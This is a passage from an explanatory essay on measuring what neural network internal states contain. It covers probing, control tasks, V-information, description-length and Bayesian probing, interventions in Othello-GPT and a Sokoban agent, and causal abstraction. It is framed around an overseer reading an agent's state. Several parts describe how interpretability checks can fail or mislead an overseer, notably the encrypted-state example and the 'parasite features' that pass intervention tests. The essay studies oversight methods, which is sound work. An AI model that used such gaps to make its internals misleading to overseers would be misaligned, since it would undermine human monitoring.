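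Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy does not show that it represents parts of speech better.

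Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag each word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a related problem with a method that extracts linguistic properties through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, but the study's other experiments indicated the opposite. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that random labels can only measure the probe. Results on random labels also depend on the internal state, because a state that makes words easy to identify makes their random labels easier to learn.

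Control tasks are still standard. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline for probes, and recent studies adapt them to test for specific shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This seems a better use of control tasks than choosing between probes, because it rules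 out a specific alternative explanation. But a difference in accuracy doesn't measure how much information is present, and it doesn't define ease of extraction.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition by making the reader part of the measure. Choose a family V of models, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any model in the family can achieve:

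H_V(F|Z) = min over q in V of − E[log₂ q(F|Z)]

H_V(F) is the same minimum when the models receive no state and have to give one fixed set of probabilities. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z→F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F|Z)

(If no model reaches the minimum, the limit that the models approach is used instead.) Xu and colleagues impose one condition on the family, which they call "optional ignorance". For any prediction the family can make, it must contain a model that makes that prediction regardless of the state. Usable information is therefore never negative, because a reader who gains nothing from the state can ignore it. Usable information is also zero when the state and the feature are independent.

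If the family contains every possible model, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear models that predict a continuous feature with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information equals the feature's variance multiplied by r², the fraction of variance explained. The r² scores for chess concepts in AlphaZero are therefore estimates, up to a scale factor, of the information a linear model can use.

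The notation has an arrow because V-information isn't symmetric. Anyone with a public key can quickly encrypt a message, but recovering the message is very hard without the private key. For a family of fast models, the message therefore provides far more V-information about the encrypted version than the encrypted version does about the message.

Xu and colleagues also designed V-information to violate the data-processing inequality. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but ordinary language-processing models can get almost no usable information from the encrypted version. Decrypting it therefore creates usable information. Xu and colleagues argue that the data-processing inequality is right for communication channels, where it limits how much anyone can transmit, but less suitable for machine learning. Models learn features so that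 they can transform the raw input into something that makes prediction easier.

The staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The usual linear probe for a yes/no concept is logistic regression, which gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. Each switch on its own is independent of the light, so when all the weights are zero, no small change to them improves the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is also a convex, bowl-shaped function of the weights, so no large change improves it either. The best linear probe therefore always gives the light a 50% chance of being on, and its usable information is 0 bits.

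A network with two hidden units recovers the full bit. One hidden unit computes max(0, z₁ − z₂) and the other computes max(0, z₂ − z₁), where z₁ and z₂ are 1 when a switch is up and 0 when it is down. Their sum is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. If the robot computes these two units itself in its next layer, the linear reader's score rises from 0 to 1 bit between layers, while the mutual information is 1 bit in both.

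### Two meanings of one probe result

No new experiment is needed to measure usable information. Training a probe from the family V and subtracting its held-out cross-entropy from H(F) estimates it, and the same number is also the lower bound on mutual information from the earlier sections. On average over test sets, and provided the family can give the feature's overall frequencies,

H(F) − cross-entropy ≤ I_V(Z→F) ≤ I(F;Z)

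The first gap exists because training may not find the best model in the family, and the second because the family may not contain the true probabilities. A linear probe's score of zero on the two light switches is a useless bound on the mutual information, which is one bit, but it is an exact estimate of the information a linear model can use.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee a lower bound on mutual information much above 2 ln N nats from N samples. For V-information, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as long as the family of predictors is simple enough and the probabilities they assign stay away from zero. Enlarging the family brings V-information closer to mutual information but makes it harder to estimate.

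*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as "observer-relative" and also uses a version for single cases. For one state z with feature value f, this is the logarithm of the probability that the best reader gives f after seeing z, minus the logarithm of the probability without z. It is negative when the reader would have predicted f better without z. An overseer could use these values to find situations that an average would hide, in which a usually readable state is misleading.

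### Usable information beyond a baseline

Hewitt and colleagues used V-information to answer Pimentel and colleagues, who had concluded from the data-processing inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt's group concluded that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. BERT adds no information to a sentence, but it makes the information already there easier to use, and V-information measures that improvement.

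They also corrected a fault in the usual comparison with a baseline. Suppose a state records a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe on this state predicts part of speech less accurately than a probe on the word alone. Subtracting the word's score from the state's gives a negative result, although the state contains exactly the information the word lacks.

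*Conditional probing* gives the baseline B to both probes. One receives B together with the state, and the other receives B with zeros in place of the state. The difference between their scores estimates

I_V(Z→F | B) = H_V(F|B) − H_V(F|B,Z)

If the probe were unrestricted and the state already identified the word, this would equal the gain defined by Pimentel and colleagues, because also giving the probe the word would add nothing. Giving a linear probe the word can add a lot, because information in the state may still be hard for it to extract.

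The experiments compared ELMo's layers again, this time with linear probes and coarse part-of-speech tags. Subtracting the baseline's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead was half as large under conditional probing, so Hewitt and Liang were partly right that easier access to the word explained it. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer successor to BERT, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers under the ordinary comparison. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word fades, while the information from context persists into much later layers. For identifying names of people and places, and for judging whether a film review was positive, both methods showed the same trend across layers.

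### The cost of finding a reader

V-information depends on whether the family V contains a good reader, even if no one can find it. In the example of the robot with the encrypted state, anyone who has the key can decrypt the state quickly. If V is the family of all fast programs, it includes one with the key written into it, so the encrypted state again has one bit of V-information. To lower this value, the overseer has to choose a family without that program or account for how hard it is to find.

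*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard a concept is to read from internal states by counting the bits needed to transmit its labels. In this setup, Alice has the states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. With a trained probe, she needs about − log₂ q(f|z) bits for each label, so predictable labels take few bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice has to convey that too. The *description length* is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe.

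Voita and Titov calculate the description length in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using few bits for weights whose exact values hardly matter. In the online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compressing them, and she and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, so she never has to send the probe. They use it to encode the next block, retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has every label. If a probe learns the concept from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits to send.

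On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without context, a standard probe was more accurate on the control task of random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Description length gave the correct ranking, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. On the next layer up, the lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. The variational code also removes hidden units the probe doesn't need. On the lowest layer, it left 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 214 and 137 for random ones.

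The description-length results were also stable. On the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the control task than for the real task in eight of ten probe designs, while description length never ranked the control task above the real one. Which of the upper two layers had the better accuracy depended on the random seed, but their ranking by description length stayed the same. The two codes agreed closely in both experiments, although they count the probe's contribution to description length in quite different ways.

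Using the states to encode the labels can't shorten the message, on average, by more than the mutual information, so description length is consistent with the original measure, but it also counts the bits the probe requires. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide which probes Alice may use and how to count their bits. Voita and Titov's total also grows with the number of labels, so it is meaningful only for a fixed dataset.

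Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure effort by the number of examples a reader needs. Both had worked on the earlier paper that called for the best possible probe, and here they accept that its argument only describes what happens with unlimited data. Their reader starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples. *Bayesian mutual information* is

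I_N(Z→F) = H_N(F) − H_N(F|Z)

where each term is the cross-entropy of the reader's current beliefs, averaged over the true distribution. With no examples and neutral beliefs, it is zero. As N grows, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the reader's family contains the truth, and V-information if it doesn't.

Unlike V-information, it can be negative. Suppose a reader with no data assumes that a unit agrees with the door two-thirds of the time, but the unit is actually unrelated to the door. The reader has one bit of uncertainty about the door when ignoring the unit. Using the unit makes the reader's predictions worse, raising the cross-entropy to ½ log₂ 1.5 + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.085 bits, so the unit provides about −0.085 bits.

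Pimentel and Cotterell found a similar pattern in real models when they trained probes on increasing amounts of text in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, from a single example to the whole collection. With very little data, the large internal states of BERT and related models gave negative scores for dependency labels because the probes overfitted, while fastText's simpler vectors gave positive ones. With plenty of English data, the states of ALBERT, a variant of BERT, provided the most information. For parts of speech, random vectors for each word slowly caught up with fastText, as expected if both identify the word and differ only in how easy they are to use. The experiments approximated the Bayesian reader with a single best set of parameters, so the results describe trained probes more than ideal reasoners.

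Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, applied Bayesian and linear probes to networks that predict properties of molecules. A network type called GIN can in theory distinguish more molecular structures than the simpler GCN. Yet linear probes for ten structural features, such as benzene rings, scored 79.9 on average with GIN and 92.5 with GCN, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They also found that some properties were as easy to read from untrained networks as from trained ones, so a readable concept is not necessarily one the network learned.

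### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more ambitious theory of information for limited observers, in response to the same dissatisfaction with the data-processing inequality. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, which are short and deterministic, so in Shannon's terms its parameters would seem to contain almost no new information. Finzi and colleagues find this absurd, and propose dividing what a bounded observer can learn from data into structure and noise.

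Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. *Epiplexity* is |P*|, the amount of structure the observer can use. The other term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is everything that still looks random to that observer.

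A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, shows why the time limit matters. The string's Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed, but almost every bit looks random to an observer who doesn't know the seed and has only a reasonable amount of time. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a small constant, which means that for this observer the string contains a lot of noise and almost nothing to learn.

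Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, which an overseer could apply to features and internal states. It would measure the uncertainty about the feature that remains after the best fast program has processed the states, and the length of that program. A state could count as readable when both are small. Finzi and colleagues estimate the program's length as the area under a network's training curve and above its final loss. Voita and Titov calculate a probe's description length in their online code in nearly the same way.

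Epiplexity doesn't fully solve the encryption problem, though. The encrypted robot's key is fixed, so a program containing the cipher and the key is short and fast, and the door would count as easy to read under the definition. But the door would probably seem hard to read in an estimate made by training a network, because training wouldn't find the key. The definition and its estimate therefore disagree in the case that motivated the search for a new measure. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, so using it to score an agent's internal state is an extrapolation.

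### The reader becomes part of the score

Limiting the reader gives up the feature that made mutual information attractive, which is that it depends only on the joint distribution of the state and the concept. "One bit about the light" now needs a description of the reader, and small differences between readers can matter a great deal:

| Reader of the two switches | Usable information about the light |
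|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 bits |
| A straight dividing line, with a separate probability for each side | 0.31 bits |
| A network with two hidden units | 1 bit |

The first two readers are both "linear" in an ordinary sense, but the second can separate "both switches down", where the light is always off, from the other three positions, where it is on two-thirds of the time. Logistic regression can't express those probabilities. Anyone who reports the usable information "for a linear reader" therefore has to specify which kind of linear reader they mean.

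Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a network stores a concept, and say that the choice must be justified from outside the theory. This approach is useful to a scientist who wants to know whether, for example, grammatical relations appear as distances between states, but less useful to an overseer who wants to know what people can read.

No one has shown that any of these families matches what a person can read. Linear probes are the usual choice because they are simple, but they can't represent some rules that a person sees at once, such as a light being on when its two switches differ. They can also weigh thousands of activations to several decimal places, which no person could do by eye. A larger network can represent the switch rule, but it exceeds a person's abilities even further. Limiting the probe to a few units, or to rules short enough to write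 down, may come closer to what a person could follow, but this is a guess that would need to be tested with people.

The right family may also change with the overseer's tools. An overseer with a trained probe reads the probe's output instead of the raw activations, and one with the encrypted robot's key could read its door as easily as the other robot's. Better tools would then raise an agent's score even if its internal state had not changed.

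## Information the agent holds but does not use

Suppose the robot drives past walls that are red half the time and white half the time. One unit in its network copies the wall's colour without error, but nothing later in the network uses that unit's output. The mutual information between the robot's state and the wall's colour is one bit, the maximum, and a simple linear probe can extract all of it. When the robot stops beside a red wall, it would have stopped whatever the unit registered, but an overseer who finds that the unit registered red might wrongly conclude that the robot stopped because of the wall.

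The score can't detect the mistake because I(F;Z) doesn't include the robot's actions. Limiting the reader doesn't help either, because even the simplest reader can recover the colour.

A high score is evidence that the agent's internal state contains information about a concept. To explain behaviour, an overseer also needs to know that this information affects the output, and does so in the way the concept's name suggests. Suppose a unit in a robot copies whether a door is open but controls only the headlights. The information affects what the robot does, but an overseer would be wrong to expect the robot to use this unit when deciding whether to drive through the door.

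Unused information must be very common in language models. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a standard transformer's states almost surely contain every property that could be computed from the prompt, including whether it has an even number of vowels. A model probably uses only a tiny fraction of these properties.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode a property that does not help with their training task. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They made tense useless by keeping only the 69,652 training pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the full data, where tense could help. Then they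 probed both networks for tense, using sentences in the past and the present.

In one design, which averages a recurrent network's states over the sentence, the probe identified tense correctly 82.9% of the time when tense could help with the task and 82.8% when it couldn't. The results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural (79.5% and 78.8%) and whether the object was (76.1% and 75.5%). Across four designs and three properties, the two figures never differed by more than 2.6 percentage points. Chance was 50%, so by Fano's inequality the network trained only on past-tense sentences still carried at least 0.34 bits of information about tense.

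Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were the product of earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest design from random vectors instead, its accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. But even with random starting vectors, networks encoded the properties about equally well whether or not they were useful for the task.

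An artificial task gave the same result. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units did the task equally well but encoded the irrelevant letter less well, so spare capacity may partly explain the result.

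These experiments show that the task didn't require the property, but they don't show that the network ignored it. A network that has seen only past-tense sentences might respond to a present-tense one in some arbitrary way. To find out whether the network uses the property, a researcher has to change the state and observe the output.

### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from the internal states of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used from the state, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered state to the part of BERT that predicts words and measured its accuracy. Because any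 deletion can make the predictions worse, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy was 94%. The other results were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
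| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech from BERT's internal state lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than five. Phrase boundaries were also easy to read, compared with a baseline of about 59% for always guessing the most common label, but deleting them did not lower accuracy.

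Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance for prediction. The rank correlation was about 0.09, but with only six properties, the study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. The properties also differ in how much of the state had to be deleted to remove them. Removing grammatical role meant deleting nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, and random deletion harmed prediction almost as much. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because they are a clear case of information that can be read from the state but isn't needed for prediction.

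Even this result depends on the setting. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for deleting random directions. Averages can also hide large differences between words. With the word hidden, deleting part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. A claim that BERT uses a property is therefore incomplete without the layer, the task and the kind of situation.

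The deletion method removes only what a linear probe can read, and it may also remove other information that correlates with the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer methods that remove information more precisely. In two of three cases, the original method harmed performance on the main task less than random deletion did, which would suggest that the property was unimportant. This did not happen with the newer methods.

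Both 2020 studies used networks that are now obsolete, so they can't show how often current models hold information without using it. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that finding information in a network, whatever its size, doesn't prove that the network uses it.

### Changing what the probe reads

Deleting information can show that behaviour depends on it. Replacing it with false information is a stronger test, because the concept then predicts what the agent should do instead. With a linear probe, the test has four steps:

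1. Train the probe. It learns a vector w for each value of the concept, and its score for that value is the product w·z.
2. Choose a situation and a value that is false there, such as "open" for a shut door. Add a multiple of that value's vector to the state, z′ = z + αw.
3. Run the rest of the network from the altered state.
4. Check whether the agent behaves as it would if the concept really had that value. Repeat the test with random vectors of similar length.

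Altering the wall-colour unit would not change the robot's behaviour. If altering a door unit makes the robot drive into a shut door, the robot uses that unit in the way its name suggests. If the headlights come on instead, the information affects the robot's behaviour, but in a different way from what the name suggests.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues applied this kind of test to Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a version trained without any games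 that began with one of the four possible opening moves was almost as accurate when the test set included such games.

Probes with one hidden layer classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, against about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because the model otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The average number of errors was 0.12, against 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06 against 2.59. The model can't have learned these boards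 from its training data, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from something like a board.

Earlier linear probes had error rates above 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that these probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine" or "yours") instead of whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6% accurate at the best layer, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" did not exceed 75% at any layer.

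A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is, in an exclusive-or pattern that linear probes can't read. Mutual information doesn't distinguish between describing a disc by colour and describing it by ownership, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But the intervention is simpler with ownership, which is the model's own concept. Adding a single vector at each layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when flipping a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when removing one.

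The model's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the model first had the whole board right with the layer where it first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the moves first, and more often towards the end. Yet changing the internal board in late positions changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the model has several ways of finding legal moves and that some of them don't need the full board. A concept can therefore pass the intervention test without being the only basis for a decision, or even the main one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout.

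### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Othello-GPT only predicts legal moves and has no goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

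The researchers probed for two concepts on every square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either concept can also have the value "never", and the labels come from the agent's later behaviour. The probes were linear and read only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. They did far better than probes that received the visible board. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over those steps, as one would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

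For the intervention, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector pointing along the long route to its first square. The test counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels in which the agent itself had to take the longer path and 200 in which it had to push a box along one. The success rates were:

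| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. This comparison makes the 56% for boxes at the first layer less impressive than it would look alone.

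In the examples the researchers examined, the intervention also changed the plan itself. Afterward, probes detected a connected path along the long route, including squares the researchers hadn't altered. This is evidence about the concept's role as well as its effect, because a signal that only pushed the agent in one direction would not be expected to produce the rest of the path.

### Measuring use from behaviour alone

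Interventions require access to the network. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, proposed a way of measuring how much an agent uses its memory just by watching it. Let A be the agent's action, X its current observation and P everything it observed and did before. They estimate

I(A; P | X)

which is the number of bits that the past provides about the action once the current observation is known. The value is zero for an agent that only reacts to what is in front of it. The past can influence the action only through the agent's memory, so any positive value shows that memory affects behaviour, without an intervention.

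The value also limits how small the memory can be. Call the content of the memory Y, and suppose it can take C different values. The memory is computed from the past, and the action depends on the past only through the memory, so

I(A; P | X) = I(A; Y | X) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ C

In the T-shaped maze from Lambrechts and colleagues' study, an agent at the junction must turn up or down depending on what it saw at the start. If both directions are equally common, that observation provides one bit of information about the correct turn, and an agent that always turns correctly needs at least two memory values. The best networks in the study held far more than one bit in memory, so the turn reveals only a small part of what they held.

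When an agent rarely needs its memory, an average over all its actions gives a weak bound. If the agent is at the junction for one step in fifty and otherwise drives ahead, the average is only 0.02 bits. Dann and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if the observer considers only selected moments, such as arrivals at the junction, as long as the selection depends only on the past and the current observation.

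Researchers tested the method on agents that had learned to play 49 Atari video games. Each agent received the last four frames, which amounts to a perfect memory of the previous three. The researchers used 10,000 recorded games per agent to estimate how many bits of information each older frame added about the action, and ignored values that could easily have arisen by chance. Use of the older frames varied sharply between games, although all the agents had the same memory. The method requires discrete observations and actions because it counts how often each combination of values occurs.

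An overseer could similarly measure I(F;A), the information that the robot's actions carry about a concept. If the actions depend on the world only through the state, the data-processing inequality gives I(F;A) ≤ I(F;Z), and the difference is the information about the concept that the state holds but the actions don't carry. In the wall-colour example, I(F;Z) is one bit and I(F;A) could be zero. But a positive I(F;A) wouldn't prove that the robot uses the wall's colour. If most red walls are in the kitchen, where the robot slows down for people, its speed carries information about the colour even though nothing reads the colour unit.

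### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding draws on the distinction between presence and use to propose three criteria for when part of a network represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform its task. The activations must also be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. She describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than strict conditions, because philosophers disagree about the details.

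A high mutual information score is evidence only for the information criterion. Harding proposes testing for use by removing the information while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and testing for misrepresentation by altering or correcting the information.

Misrepresentation matters because people often want to explain a network's failures. In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if an internal state can misrepresent a word. For Harding, a state misrepresents an input when it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks, which usually makes the system perform worse.

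Mutual information measures how closely the robot's door unit and the door vary together, but it doesn't specify which readings are errors. An inverted copy of the unit, which is usually wrong, therefore gets the same score. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, presents this as a basic problem for accounts of representation that rely on mutual information, since they don't explain how one group of atoms can be wrong about something. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two ways to add a standard for error. One is to specify the system's task. The other is to specify the format in which information is usable, such as a linear one, and count the mistakes of the best decoder for that format.

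*Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees with Harding about information and largely about use, but leaves out the third criterion, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. The third criterion can help an overseer even if this question isn't settled. After an accident, the overseer can use it to distinguish an agent whose state was wrong about the door from one whose state was right but who ignored it.

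### When any network passes the test

Interventions may not be enough to show that an agent uses a concept, because they have a weakness similar to that of powerful probes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined *causal abstraction*, a framework for deciding whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network does this, a researcher runs it on two sentences, one with the giver named first and one with the giver named second, and replaces part of its state for one sentence with the corresponding part for the other. If that part plays the role of the stored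 variable, the answer for the example above should switch to "Kristi". The score is the fraction of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

The relevant part of the state may not be a set of individual units, so researchers first re-code the state with an invertible function, the *alignment map*. They then swap part of the re-coded state and convert it back. They train the map to make the swaps succeed. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

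Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
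- The network solves the task.

The map can succeed by acting as a lookup table. Each state identifies its input, so the map can re-code the state as the value of any variable the algorithm calculates, plus the rest of the state's information. A swap then creates a combination that may never occur naturally, and the map can convert it back into whatever state produces the required answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation, passing the test shows nothing about how the network works.

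The experiments suggest that an agent can hold information it does not use. A powerful nonlinear map scored 100% on the sentence task when applied to untrained language models with random parameters, although the models couldn't do the task at all. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

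The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's score was low. This suggests that a useful safeguard is to test interventions on situations that differ systematically from those used to find them. The safeguard is incomplete, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models.

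Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this as a reasonable heuristic, because later parts of a network can easily read linearly decodable information. It acknowledges that small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences nonlinearly, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable that way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is an independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise see no principled way to choose how powerful the map should be.

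Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps aren't safe either. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male (−1) or female (+1). Like the robot's wall-colour unit, this neuron has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. The alignment map then combines the neuron with this direction by using a new direction at 45 degrees to both.

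Suppose the verb direction has the value −0.5 for a singular subject and +0.5 for a plural one. A researcher takes a sentence about a man and swaps in the combined value from a sentence about a woman. The swap spreads the gender difference of 2 equally over the two original directions, so the value of the verb direction rises by 1, from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model writes "the man next to the counter are". This makes gender appear to control the number of the verb, but the model never uses the gender neuron.

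The researchers call such a combination a "parasite feature". Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found examples in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that behaving like the algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

This problem is less likely in the Othello and Sokoban experiments, because the researchers trained their probes only to read a concept, not to produce a particular change in behaviour. In the gender example, a probe that reads only the added neuron gives a vector that has no effect when added to the state. But if most of the women in the training sentences appeared in plural subjects, the probe might also rely on the verb direction, and its vector would then change the verb. An overseer can reduce this risk by varying the concepts independently in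 the probe's training data.

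## How much of the state human language can describe

Every measurement so far started with a concept someone chose, so even perfect scores don't show what else the state contains. An overseer worried about something no one chose to measure needs a measurement that starts from the state instead. One approach is to describe the state in words and check how much of it can be rebuilt from the description.

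### Turning the bound round

The Barber–Agakov bound also works in this direction. Let T be a text generated from the state Z alone, and let q(z|t) be a model that reads the text and assigns probability densities to possible states. Swapping the roles in the earlier formula gives

I(Z;T) ≥ h(Z) + E[log₂ q(Z|T)]

where h(Z) = − E[log₂ p(Z)] is the differential entropy of a continuous state. (A language model that reads text has only countably many states, so strictly the formula needs a little added noise.) As before, the gap is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

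Suppose the state is a single number that follows a bell curve with variance σ², and a reader of the text can guess it well enough to explain 75% of the variance. The squared error then averages σ²/4. If q is a bell curve with this variance, centred on the guess, then h(Z) is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), the average of log₂ q is −½ log₂(2πeσ²/4), and

I(Z;T) ≥ ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

If the number is instead spread evenly over an interval, its entropy is 0.25 bits lower for the same variance, and the bound falls to 0.75 bits.

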